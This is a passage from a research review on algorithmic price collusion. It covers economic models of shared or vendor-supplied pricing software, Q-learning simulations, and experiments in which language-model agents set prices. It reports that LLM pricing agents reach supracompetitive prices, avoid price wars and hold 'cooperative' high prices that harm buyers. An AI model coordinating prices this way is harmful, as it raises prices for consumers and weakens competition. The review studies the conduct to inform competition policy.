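Firms can also make the same mistakes about their customers. Jo and colleagues study two firms that sell the same product and offer each customer either a default price or a discount, as ride-hailing apps do. Some customers would pay the default price, and the rest buy only at a discount. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict which kind of customer it faces. The two algorithms' errors may be independent, identical, or partly correlated.

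When both firms offer the same price, customers choose between them at random. When the prices differ, most customers who could afford the higher price choose the cheaper firm, but some pay more because they didn't compare. The larger this share, the less price-sensitive customers are. At its maximum of one half, they ignore the price difference.

Suppose the default price is 30, the discount price is 10, and costs are zero. Suppose also that half of customers would pay 30, a tenth don't compare prices, and each algorithm is right 80 percent of the time.

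| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers willing to pay 30 who do pay it** | 67% | 80% |
| **Customers needing the discount who get no offer they accept** | 4% | 20% |
| **The two firms' combined revenue per customer** | 16.52 | 17.00 |

With independent algorithms, a customer whom one firm wrongly refuses a discount can often get it from the other. With identical algorithms, the customer can't, because both firms make the same error. Jo and colleagues prove that customers are always worse off as the algorithms' errors become more correlated, as long as both firms find it best to follow their algorithms.

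Firms also lose sales from correlation when both refuse a discount to someone who needs it. In the example, customers who would pay 30 bring in 2.56 more per head, and those who need the discount bring in 1.60 less. Firms gain on balance only if customers are sensitive enough to price, since otherwise a firm with the higher price loses few customers to a cheaper rival. The paper's formula implies that firms in this example gain only if the careless share is below 25 percent.

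Firms may accept worse predictions to get this protection. With the same numbers, the two firms would earn slightly more from a shared algorithm that was right 77 percent of the time than from independent ones that were right 80 percent of the time. Jo and colleagues also simulated competitions in which firms chose what type of algorithm to train or whether to share training data. These choices could produce correlated predictions without the firms communicating about prices.

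The override objection has less force here. In the example, when two rival firms use the same algorithm and it predicts a willing customer, a firm earns 12 on average by charging 30 and only 9.2 by charging 10. Following the prediction is the firm's own best choice, so no threat or delegation is necessary. However, this result depends on the model allowing only two prices. A firm can undercut its rival only by cutting its price by two-thirds, and it would be much more tempted to do so if it could charge 28 instead.

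### A vendor that sells to every competitor

In Harrington's models, the vendor has a goal, whereas in the two theories above, nobody designs the algorithm to raise prices. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, two firms sell similar products, and demand changes too fast for them to follow. A vendor offers software for a flat fee that can adjust prices to each change, and designs it to maximise its licence income.

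In this model, the vendor sets prices below the monopoly level, even though monopoly prices would earn its clients more, because lower prices increase what firms will pay for the software. That amount depends on the difference between a firm's profit as a client and its profit if it stays out while its rival subscribes. High prices raise both profits, because a firm that stays out can undercut a rival whose software keeps prices high. Starting from the monopoly price, a small cut barely reduces the clients' profits but noticeably reduces the profit of a firm that stays out. The vendor keeps cutting until the average price is the same as under competition.

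The vendor does, however, make prices follow demand more closely. A firm that designed its own software would limit its price increases when demand was strong, for fear of losing customers to its rival. The vendor's software responds to demand as a monopolist would, as if each client cared as much about its rival's profit as about its own (a profit weight of 1, in the terms used in research on shareholders). This raises the clients' profit without helping firms that don't use the software, because those firms cannot adjust their prices to demand and their profit depends only on their rival's average price.

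In Harrington's numerical example, the average price is about 79, far below the average monopoly price of 130. If the firms designed their own software, prices would range from about 64 to 93 as demand varied. The vendor's software widens that range to between 54 and 104. Average total sales stay the same, but buyers are worse off because they pay most when they want the product most, and the occasional low prices don't make up for it. By the paper's profit formulas, the firms' profit before the fee is only about 0.3 percent higher than with their own software. The extra price swings are larger when products are more alike, because the vendor's software doesn't account for the competition that would otherwise tie prices more closely to costs.

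### When a vendor raises prices without an agreement

Average prices can still rise without an agreement when demand is stable. Better forecasts are then worth little, so the vendor instead sells a way to commit to a higher price. In the model, only one firm buys the software, and its rival responds by raising its own price somewhat. This increase occurs only because the firms do not share the software. With the example's numbers but no variation in demand, the client would charge about 86 and its rival 81, compared with 79 under competition.

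How the vendor earns its money also matters. Harrington rules out two arrangements by assumption. If the vendor took a share of its clients' profit, it would want them to charge the monopoly price. If the software could detect whether a rival had also subscribed, it could set the monopoly price only when both firms were clients and compete hard otherwise, which would remove the reward for staying out. Neither arrangement requires any agreement between the firms. Harrington therefore accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' knowledge.

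Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, point to two more such incentives. A marketplace that takes a commission on sales earns more when prices are higher, and a vendor of repricing software may keep its subscribers longer if it steers them away from price wars. In the experiment, people designed simple pricing rules on a dashboard, and the rules then competed for 50 periods. The researchers added features common in commercial products, such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these additions raised prices, mainly because people chose higher starting prices and more lenient rules. Prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule, which copies a rival's last move. The vendor in such a market influences prices without setting them, so a theory that covers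 only recommended prices would leave out that influence.

Clients in Harrington's first model cannot change the software's prices, so the model faces the same objection as Cao and Hu's. Harrington and Ortner address this by letting clients override the recommended price. Clients are then tempted to charge less than recommended when demand is strong and more when it is weak. The vendor deters this by refusing future service to any firm that departs from its recommendations. Prices come close to those under full delegation if firms care a lot about future profit, but firms that care only about the present accept only the prices they would have designed themselves. The average price stays at the competitive level throughout.

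This model assumes a very large number of firms, each too small to affect the vendor's income. Cutting off a disobedient client therefore costs the vendor nothing, which makes the threat to do so believable. The threat would be less believable from a vendor whose only clients in a town were three hotels, because cutting one off would lose it a third of its local income.

### The vendor as the hub of a cartel

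The result changes when the vendor works for its clients as a group. *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* models a data company that coordinates competitors' prices through its algorithm and recommends a price above the competitive level. The more useful the software is to clients, the higher the markup it can support. Any firm can refuse the software and undercut the cartel, but it must then guess at demand. When demand varies more, a firm loses more money by guessing, so the vendor can raise prices further before its clients leave.

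Harrington adds that software vendors are well placed to run a cartel. A manufacturer that suggests retail prices has trouble adjusting them to each local market and seeing what shops actually charge. A pricing vendor routinely adjusts prices to local markets, and its clients send it data on what they charge. This makes a vendor's forecasting skill ambiguous evidence of collusion. If a vendor had no such skill, it would be hard to see what firms were paying for except coordination. A skilled vendor has a legitimate product to sell, but could also support a more profitable cartel.

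*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, compares software that uses shared client data to respond to changes in a rival's demand with software that cannot. With shared data, each seller's price responds more strongly to both its own demand and its rival's, and the sellers' prices become more correlated. Both effects are stronger when one vendor designs the software for all sellers. Correlated prices are therefore weak evidence of collusion among clients of one vendor.

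### Better forecasts and the temptation to undercut

Better forecasts can also change whether collusion lasts. Suppose two firms sell identical products at a collusive price and split the earnings, which total 100 in a good month and 40 in a bad one. Good and bad months are equally common. A firm that undercuts its rival takes all of that month's earnings, but collusion then ends and neither firm makes any profit afterward.

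Undercutting gains a firm 35 on average if the firms can't tell which kind of month it is. If they can, a firm can wait for a good month and gain 50. Future collusion is worth 35 a month, or about 43 today in total to a firm that values each month's profit at 55 percent of the month before. That is enough to deter a firm from undercutting if it can't predict demand, but not if it can. Firms that can predict demand would have to settle for a lower price in good months to make undercutting less attractive.

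Forecasts can also make cheating easier to detect. O'Connor and Wilson (2019), in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, study two firms that see their own sales but not each other's prices. Two separate shocks can reduce demand, and if both occur at once, neither firm sells anything. A firm that sells nothing therefore can't tell whether its rival undercut it or both shocks occurred. To deter cheating, the firms must start a price war whenever this happens, even if neither has cheated.

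O'Connor and Wilson then suppose that AI lets both firms predict one of the shocks. When they know it won't occur, a firm that sells nothing knows its rival cheated. The firms can also fit their prices to demand, which makes collusion more profitable, and the price wars that follow a real collapse in demand may be shorter. But each firm also learns when cheating would be most profitable. Depending on how likely the shocks are and how much the firms value the future, the forecasts can make collusion possible where it wasn't before or break up a working cartel. In their numerical examples, consumers lose whenever firms can hold the monopoly price both before and after the technology arrives. O'Connor and Wilson report that Miklós-Thal and Tucker reached a similarly mixed result from a different model of collusion.

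These models assume that every firm has forecasts, but a vendor working for a cartel can choose how much each client learns. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that such a vendor does best with "upper censorship". The vendor tells firms about weaker demand but recommends a single price for a range of strong demand, so that they don't learn when undercutting would be most profitable. Prices therefore stop rising once demand reaches that range, and under some conditions they exceed the monopoly price. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, also by Sugaya and Wolitzky, uses similar logic to explain why some real cartels have hidden each member's sales and prices from the others.

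Whether colluding firms gain from having demand information concealed depends on how patient they are. For an experiment with two levels of demand, *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) predicts that moderately patient firms earn more from collusion if they know nothing about demand than if they know everything, while more patient firms earn more if they know everything. Below a certain level of patience, firms earn more with partial concealment than with full concealment or full disclosure. A vendor can therefore make collusion more stable by giving its clients less accurate information than it has, which the clients of an honest forecasting service would not want.

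### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares the main models by what determines prices and why a firm goes along with them.

| | What shapes the prices | Why firms follow them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cao and Hu** | Retraining on both sellers' profits | Assumed | High or low prices, depending on fidelity and the starting preference |
| **Jo and colleagues** | Shared errors about customers | Best choice between two fixed prices | Customers lose as errors become more alike |
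| ***The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*** | Licence income | Assumed once a firm pays | Same average price but wider swings, if demand varies enough |
| **Harrington and Ortner** | Licence income | Vendor cuts off firms that don't | Same average price, wider swings |
| ***Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm*** | Clients' joint profit | Leaving means losing the forecasts | Higher average price |

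The models of Harrington and of Harrington and Ortner fit specialised software best, because they describe a vendor that designs prices for a known market. A company that sells a general-purpose model has little reason to work out the best price for hotel rooms in one city, since a hotel's subscription adds little to the company's income. Cao and Hu's theory suits that company better, but it assumes that the vendor learns from sellers' profits, and there is little evidence that foundation models receive such data. The theory of Jo and colleagues is the easiest to apply to firms that build on one foundation model, because it requires only that rivals' predictions be wrong for the same customers, not that a vendor plan prices strategically or retrain its model.

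### Predictions that data could check

Harrington proposes a test based on the adoption rate, the share of competitors that use the vendor's software. The average price clients charge should rise with adoption if the firms agreed to adopt the software, and stay the same if they decided independently. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of this research, adds that under an agreement clients should also charge more on average than non-clients. Some of the necessary data are public, and studies of rental and fuel software have looked at the link between adoption and prices. Someone with access to the algorithm could also check whether its recommended prices rise with adoption at most levels of demand.

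Prices that rise as more firms adopt a shared algorithm are better evidence of harm than of an agreement. In Cao and Hu's theory, advice to charge a high price is profitable only if the rival is likely to receive it too, so prices could rise with adoption even if no firm had agreed to anything. Prices could also rise this way if more firms used the same error-prone predictions of what customers will pay. Rising prices rule out only the alternative to an agreement that Harrington considers, in which the vendor maximises its licence income.

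Price patterns within a market could help separate the explanations. A vendor that maximises licence income makes prices climb steeply when demand is strong, whereas the censoring vendor in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model keeps them flat. A cartel's markup should be larger where demand is harder to predict. If retraining is the cause, prices should shift after the vendor releases a new version trained on its clients' results, and they should depend on how much randomness the firms allow in the advice. A firm's internal records might also show that it chose the less accurate of two models because a competitor used it, as the theory of Jo and colleagues predicts.

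## Simulated markets of self-taught pricing algorithms

Simulations let researchers observe how pricing software behaves, which economic models have to assume. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and learn from the profits they earn, and researchers record the prices they settle on. In most of these studies, each firm trains its own copy of the same program. The copies have the same design but don't share data or a vendor, so the firms have less in common than two subscribers to one pricing service would.

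### How Q-learning sets prices

Most of the simulated programs use a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of scores, with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. A score estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. Each period has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices both firms charged last period.
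2. It charges the price with the highest score in that row, or occasionally a random price, so that it also learns about the alternatives.
3. It records its profit and the new situation.
4. It moves the score of the price it charged part of the way toward that profit plus the best score in the new row, discounted because later profit counts for less.

Suppose a price has a score of 5.00, the firm earns 0.30 by charging it, and the highest score in the next row is 5.20. If next period's profit counts for 95 percent as much as this period's, the new estimate of the price's score is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20, or 5.24. A program that moves the old score 15 percent of the way toward that estimate raises it to 5.036. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one score.

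### High prices backed by punishment

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete in a market where each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each program chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and stored both firms' last prices. Its table therefore had 225 rows and 3,375 scores. The programs often set prices at random at first but gradually stopped doing so.

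The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average collusion index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. For one typical combination, the index was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The index was still 0.76 when one of two firms had half the other's costs.

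To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. After a cut from 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54, regardless of the cut's size. In more than 95 percent of cases, the response made the original cut unprofitable.

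Punishment cannot work if the programs don't remember past prices or don't care about future profit. When the researchers took away the programs' memory, the index was only slightly higher than it would be under competitive pricing. That competitive level could be as high as 0.12, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. When next period's profit counted for only 35 percent as much as this period's, the index fell to 0.16. These controls are good evidence that punishment supported the high prices in the main experiment, which would make those prices collusive even under the strict definition.

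### High prices without a threat

Other programs reach high prices with no punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated two firms that sell an identical product. Each unit costs the firms 2 and customers pay up to 10, so the competitive price is just above 2 and the monopoly price is 10. The programs had no memory of past prices and were set to maximize only current profit.

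Programs that learned only from the prices they charged reached a median price of 8.34 over 100 runs and never ended below 5.06. Programs that also calculated what each alternative price would have earned against the rival's actual price all settled at 2.13. They took about 105 periods to settle, while some of the simpler programs took 4,600.

In one run, both of the simpler programs settled on a price of 8.89, which earned each firm about 3.45 per period. Either firm could have charged 8, taken every customer and earned 6. But the programs had tried lower prices early on, when the rival often charged even less and they sold nothing. Those prices kept their low scores because the programs never tried them again.

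Asker and colleagues largely prevented high prices by programming the algorithms to assume that a higher price never sells more units. No run then ended with a price above 3.84. Calculating what other prices would have earned was less effective at lowering prices when the algorithms remembered past prices and valued future profit. In that case, the median price was 6.25 for algorithms that made this calculation and 10 for those that didn't.

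*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how learning errors can keep two programs at a high price. Suppose two programs play the price game from the start of the report and learn only from their own profits. While both price high, each scores the high price at about 3. One then tries the low price, earns 3.5 and switches to it. The other, now earning only 1.5, soon switches too. Both then earn 2, so their scores for the low price fall toward 2. They rarely try the high price in this phase, so its score stays close to 3, and both eventually switch back to it.

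Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The programs experiment independently, but their errors become correlated because each firm's profit depends on both prices. The effect disappears if a program updates all its scores at the same speed, which it can do when it calculates what other prices would have earned. Coupling can also lead programs to make different choices from each other. In a model of online advertising auctions, they learn to divide the keywords between them.

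Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar conclusion from simulations of battery operators that buy and sell stored power. They argue that seemingly collusive behavior could result from the algorithms exploring too little rather than from sophisticated strategy, in which case better software might lead to more competition.

The founding study's team replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and they distinguish those cases from real collusion by the amount and type of exploration. They attribute the high prices that Asker and colleagues found to the programs' method of exploration and optimistic starting scores. More exploration only partly lowered prices in that market. With the most random experimentation Asker and colleagues tried, the median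 price was still 4.15, about twice the competitive price.

### The time scale and the choice of program

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that the programs of Calvano and colleagues would ever benefit a firm. With next period's profit counting for 95 percent of this period's, everything a firm earns after period 165 makes up less than 0.1 percent of its total discounted profit. The programs need at least 400,000 periods to settle. During the first 165, they charge random prices almost every time. They earn more than the competitive profit in that phase only because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competition.

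A firm that changes prices every few minutes would hardly discount the next period's profits, so distant profits would matter more to it. Den Boer and colleagues found that, in a version of the simulation with only two prices, the share of runs that ended in stable strategies with punishment fell to zero as the firms became extremely patient.

They also question the evidence of punishment. In the two-price version, they built two strategies that respond to a forced price cut with a brief price war and then return to the high price, even though the strategies aren't best replies to each other. A price war after a cut therefore doesn't prove that fear of punishment keeps prices high. This objection is weaker against the original experiment, where each program's strategy was an exact best reply in about half the sessions and fell short by 0.2 percent of profit on average.

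Calvano and colleagues had themselves raised the objection that the programs take too long to learn. They pointed out that prices start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms would probably train their software offline, in a simulated market, before using it. Offline training would answer the objection if what a program learned against one opponent also worked against another.

The remaining objection comes from den Boer and colleagues, who note that the result depends on both firms using the same program and argue that it is not stable once a firm can choose a different one. They show that a reasonable and simple alternative can outperform Q-learning. On this view, most of the coordination has already happened when both firms adopt the slow program. A common vendor weakens this objection because rivals can end up with the same program without agreeing on it or even knowing that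 they share it.

In the market Asker and colleagues simulated, prices were high only if both firms used the simpler program, which did not calculate what other prices would have earned. If either firm used a program that did, both charged 2.13. A firm therefore never did worse with the simpler program, whatever its rival used, so two firms could each choose it without an agreement.

### Same design, different partners

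Two experiments tested how far a common design helps programs collude when they have not trained together. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner of the same design, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered to slightly below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that could still be tens of thousands of periods.

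Asker and colleagues found a similar drop in a market with a monopoly price of 10. Their simpler programs charged 9.08 on average against the partners they had trained with, and 4.71 against programs from other training runs. Even the lower price was well above the competitive level of at most 2.57.

Most of the coordination therefore came from the programs' shared history, not from their design. Each pair had learned its own prices and its own way to respond to price cuts. Neither experiment set out to test the case where a vendor gives both firms the same trained program, with the same finished table of scores. Calvano and colleagues also ask whether programs of the same type coordinate more easily, but leave the question to later research.

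Some of the theory also assumes that the pricing programs are similar. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) points out that Banchio and Mantegazza's exact solution for the price game requires both programs to experiment equally often. That assumption fits two copies of one product better than two products from different vendors.

### Trading programs with the same bias

Learning errors that all the programs share can also raise profits in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders with private information about an asset that use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly reflects what they know and little profit remains. They earn more together if each trades less, and the programs learned to do so without communicating.

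Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that make trading programs hold back. When other investors' trades add little noise to the price, the programs can tell from a price movement that someone has traded too heavily, and they punish the heavy trading. When there is a lot of noise, they can't detect heavy trading reliably, but they still hold back. Heavy trades sometimes lose a lot through bad luck, and the programs then abandon them before learning that they are profitable on average. Because all the programs learn the same way, they all become too cautious.

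The second mechanism is the clearest example here of similar algorithms having the same effect as an agreement. If one trader is too cautious, its rivals would normally benefit because they could trade more heavily. If all traders are too cautious, their joint profit rises. Rivals that bought their software from the same vendor could all acquire this bias without exchanging any data.

### Programs that ignore rivals

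Many real pricing programs estimate demand from a firm's own prices and sales, without data on competitors. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies what happens when such programs compete. Its model includes random changes in demand, which most earlier theory left out.

In one example, a firm that charges p while its rival charges q sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units on average, and costs are zero. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If the rival's price varies independently, a firm that ignores it will correctly find that raising its own price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit. If both prices always move together, the same increase appears to reduce its sales by only 0.6 units, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. The firm's best price then appears to be 2.5 ÷ (2 × 0.6), or 2.08, which is the monopoly price.

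In Wu and Zeevi's model, each firm adds its own random variation to its prices. If the variation fades too quickly, prices can end up almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels. If it continues, prices reach the competitive level, but the firms lose revenue by experimenting. A firm that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates avoids this loss and earns more than one that doesn't. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every firm should choose a program that includes rivals' prices, which leads to competitive prices.

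This differs from what Asker and colleagues found, which was that a firm lost nothing by using the simpler program. The results differ partly because their comparison of programs left out the cost of continued experiments. Wu and Zeevi also cite a 2026 study by Baek and colleagues in which firms that ignore rivals and experiment only at the start can settle on prices above the competitive level.

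The competitive result requires sellers to experiment independently. Wu and Zeevi contrast their sellers, who learn separately, with those in Cao and Hu's theory, whose prices are correlated because they use the same model. A vendor that raised and lowered all its clients' prices together would create the misleading pattern in the example above. It could recommend monopoly prices to every client just by misreading their sales data. It could avoid this error by varying each client's price separately.

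### From a common design to a pretrained model

In the simulations, rivals can reach high prices even when they share only the design of their software. But a shared design is not enough, since two identical programs that maximize only current profit compete if they can calculate what other prices would have earned. Sharing a program is most harmful when the program has a flaw that raises profits only if every firm's software has it.

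A foundation model differs from these programs in ways that could make collusion easier or harder. It doesn't start with arbitrary scores, so the objection about 850,000 periods of learning doesn't apply. Two firms can also use the same trained model, which the experiments with new partners did not test. But a foundation model has learned from its training text that customers buy less when prices rise, and that knowledge alone brought prices close to the competitive level in one of the simulated markets. Spontaneous coupling also requires programs that keep revising their scores based on their own profits. A language model with fixed training has no such scores, although it can still respond to past prices included in its instructions. Simulations of programs that start with no knowledge cannot show which of these differences matters most.

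## Pricing experiments with the same and different language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests what happens when language models set prices, and its August 2026 version adds a much newer model.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish and colleagues reused the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each firm had its own agent running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In every round, the agent received its instructions, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents did not have the demand formula, could not send messages, and were not told that the rival was software. OpenAI did not train on their queries, so the retraining in Cao and Hu's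 theory cannot explain the results.

The researchers first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and it took at most 100 rounds, far fewer than the Q-learning programs needed to settle.

The main experiment compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" suggested risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither mentioned coordination or retaliation.

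Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the average profit gives a collusion index of 0.55. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about competitors.

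Not knowing how price affects sales does not explain why the agents set these prices instead of competing. Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more, and agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials.

### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggest a reason. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were rare, and what a model writes may not be what drives its decisions. Fish and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the plans directly. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

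Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price. But both tests erased them in the same way and the prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. Four cents is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it is the effect on a single decision and could build up over many rounds.

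It is less clear whether the agents actually punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on the two prices of the round before. Under the profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next round, and the agent's own prices changed slowly. On these estimates, a lasting cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price by about 2 cents, which is too little to deter the cut. With this demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would raise its profit from 32.7 to 34.5 per round, even with its rival's price down from 1.80 to 1.78. An average can hide a few harsh price wars, but the evidence that the agents feared punishment is stronger than the evidence that punishment would have made a cut unprofitable. The case for collusion is therefore weaker than for the Q-learning programs under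 the strict definition, which requires a working scheme of punishment.

Fish and colleagues tested unlike sellers by giving two GPT-4 agents different prompts, and did not test a mix of models. Both agents still priced above the competitive level. The agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less, but it charged less than it would have against a copy with its own prompt.

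### The same test on other models

Three repeats of this experiment gave different results. In one, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt again in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to high. After two years of progress in the models, the average price was still high, at 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The profits correspond to an index of 0.43.

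The rerun in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price fell below the competitive level. Prompt wording mattered as much as before, but the whole range of prices was lower.

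*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a paper from the consultancy Keystone by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, reports a contrary result. They gave the profit prompt to pairs of GPT-4o agents and pairs of o3-mini agents, both OpenAI models, and ran each market for 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices drifted down toward the competitive level. The o3-mini pairs reached it after 500 to 700 rounds, while the GPT-4o pairs took longer and sometimes had not reached it by the end. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models compete harder.

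GPT-5.2 is a more capable model than o3-mini, so its high prices count against that explanation. The length of the runs is a better explanation. An o3-mini market stopped at round 300 would not yet have reached the competitive price, and nobody has run the GPT-5.2 markets past that point. Keystone ran only eight markets per model, and GPT-4o found the best price in only a third of its runs as a sole seller, a test that Fish and colleagues treat as a minimum requirement. Still, the result challenges conclusions drawn from short runs. How reassuring it is depends on how often a business changes its prices. A shop that changes them once a day would need well over a year to complete 500 rounds, while a seller that changes them hourly would need about three weeks.

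### Four vendors in one market

These experiments all used the same model on both sides. Lee varied the models in the four-firm market described at the start of the report, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The experiment used the cheapest model from each of four vendors, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and DeepSeek's Flash model. Every agent got a shortened version of the profit prompt, a table of all four firms' prices over the last 20 rounds, and space for two short notes to itself.

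Lee tested eleven kinds of market. In four, all firms ran the same model. In six, two firms ran one model and two ran another, and in the last, each firm ran a different one. Lee ran each kind 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the last 50 rounds. The table also gives an index of consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, where 1 is the competitive level and 0 is the monopoly level.

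| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Consumer index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude only** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| **Gemini only** | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek only** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| **GPT only** | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
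| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| **Claude and GPT** | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek and GPT** | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| **All four** | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

Prices varied widely between models even when all firms in a market used the same one. Claude firms usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20. The GPT markets have a negative index because their prices were so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other firms' prices, so the market followed whichever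 firm had changed its price last.

Four of the Gemini markets show how a shared model can coordinate firms on a price that is bad for everyone. Every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50, although the vendors' default temperature allows answers to vary. Copies of a model usually agreed less closely in the matching experiments. Most Gemini markets later lowered their prices, but four stayed at 3.00 permanently, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Lee's demand formula implies that at this price about 93 percent of customers buy nothing and each firm earns less than half its competitive profit.

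### Whether mixing models lowers prices

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for same-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, in *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The two averages are hard to interpret because GPT took part in four of the seven kinds of mixed market but only one of the four kinds of same-model market. Without GPT, the order reverses, with mixed markets averaging 0.66 and same-model markets 0.58. A comparison of all mixed with all same-model markets therefore depends heavily on which models the experimenter included.

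Lee also compared each mixed market with the average of its members' same-model markets. The index was 0.92 when Gemini and Claude competed, compared with an average of 0.76 in their same-model markets. It was also higher than the average when Gemini competed with DeepSeek (0.73, compared with 0.48), but lower when Claude did (0.33, compared with 0.52). With all four models in the market, the index was 0.02, compared with 0.40, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price.

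That last result is the best evidence that variety protects customers, but it is fragile. If the labels "mixed" and "same-model" were shuffled at random among the runs, a difference this large would appear only 1.7 percent of the time. Lee made seven such comparisons, however, which makes a chance result this striking more likely. The standard correction for this raises the figure to 11.7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold, and none of the other six effects passes either. A different test, which compares the ranks of the runs instead of their averages, gives 4.9 percent after correction. The increase in the Gemini and Claude markets would also pass, so this test supports a harm from mixing those two models as much as a benefit from mixing four.

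Lee explains the pattern by how high a model's opening price is and when the model stops adjusting. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude firms responded to a rival's new price cut with a cut of their own about half the time. After that, they almost stopped changing prices and responded to only about one new cut in five, so the price level reached by then tended to last. Gemini opens at the highest price and is still at the highest price when it stops cutting, which leaves its partners at a high price. The opening price can't fully explain the pattern, since DeepSeek firms opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, but ended much lower because they kept cutting. Lee did not run the obvious test of the explanation, which is to change a model's opening price.

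On this account, two firms can keep prices high if their models start high and stop undercutting at about the same time, which models from different vendors can do as well as models from the same one. A model that never settles has the opposite effect. Two firms using GPT were enough to keep nearly every market they joined from reaching a stable price.

### The firm that leads earns less

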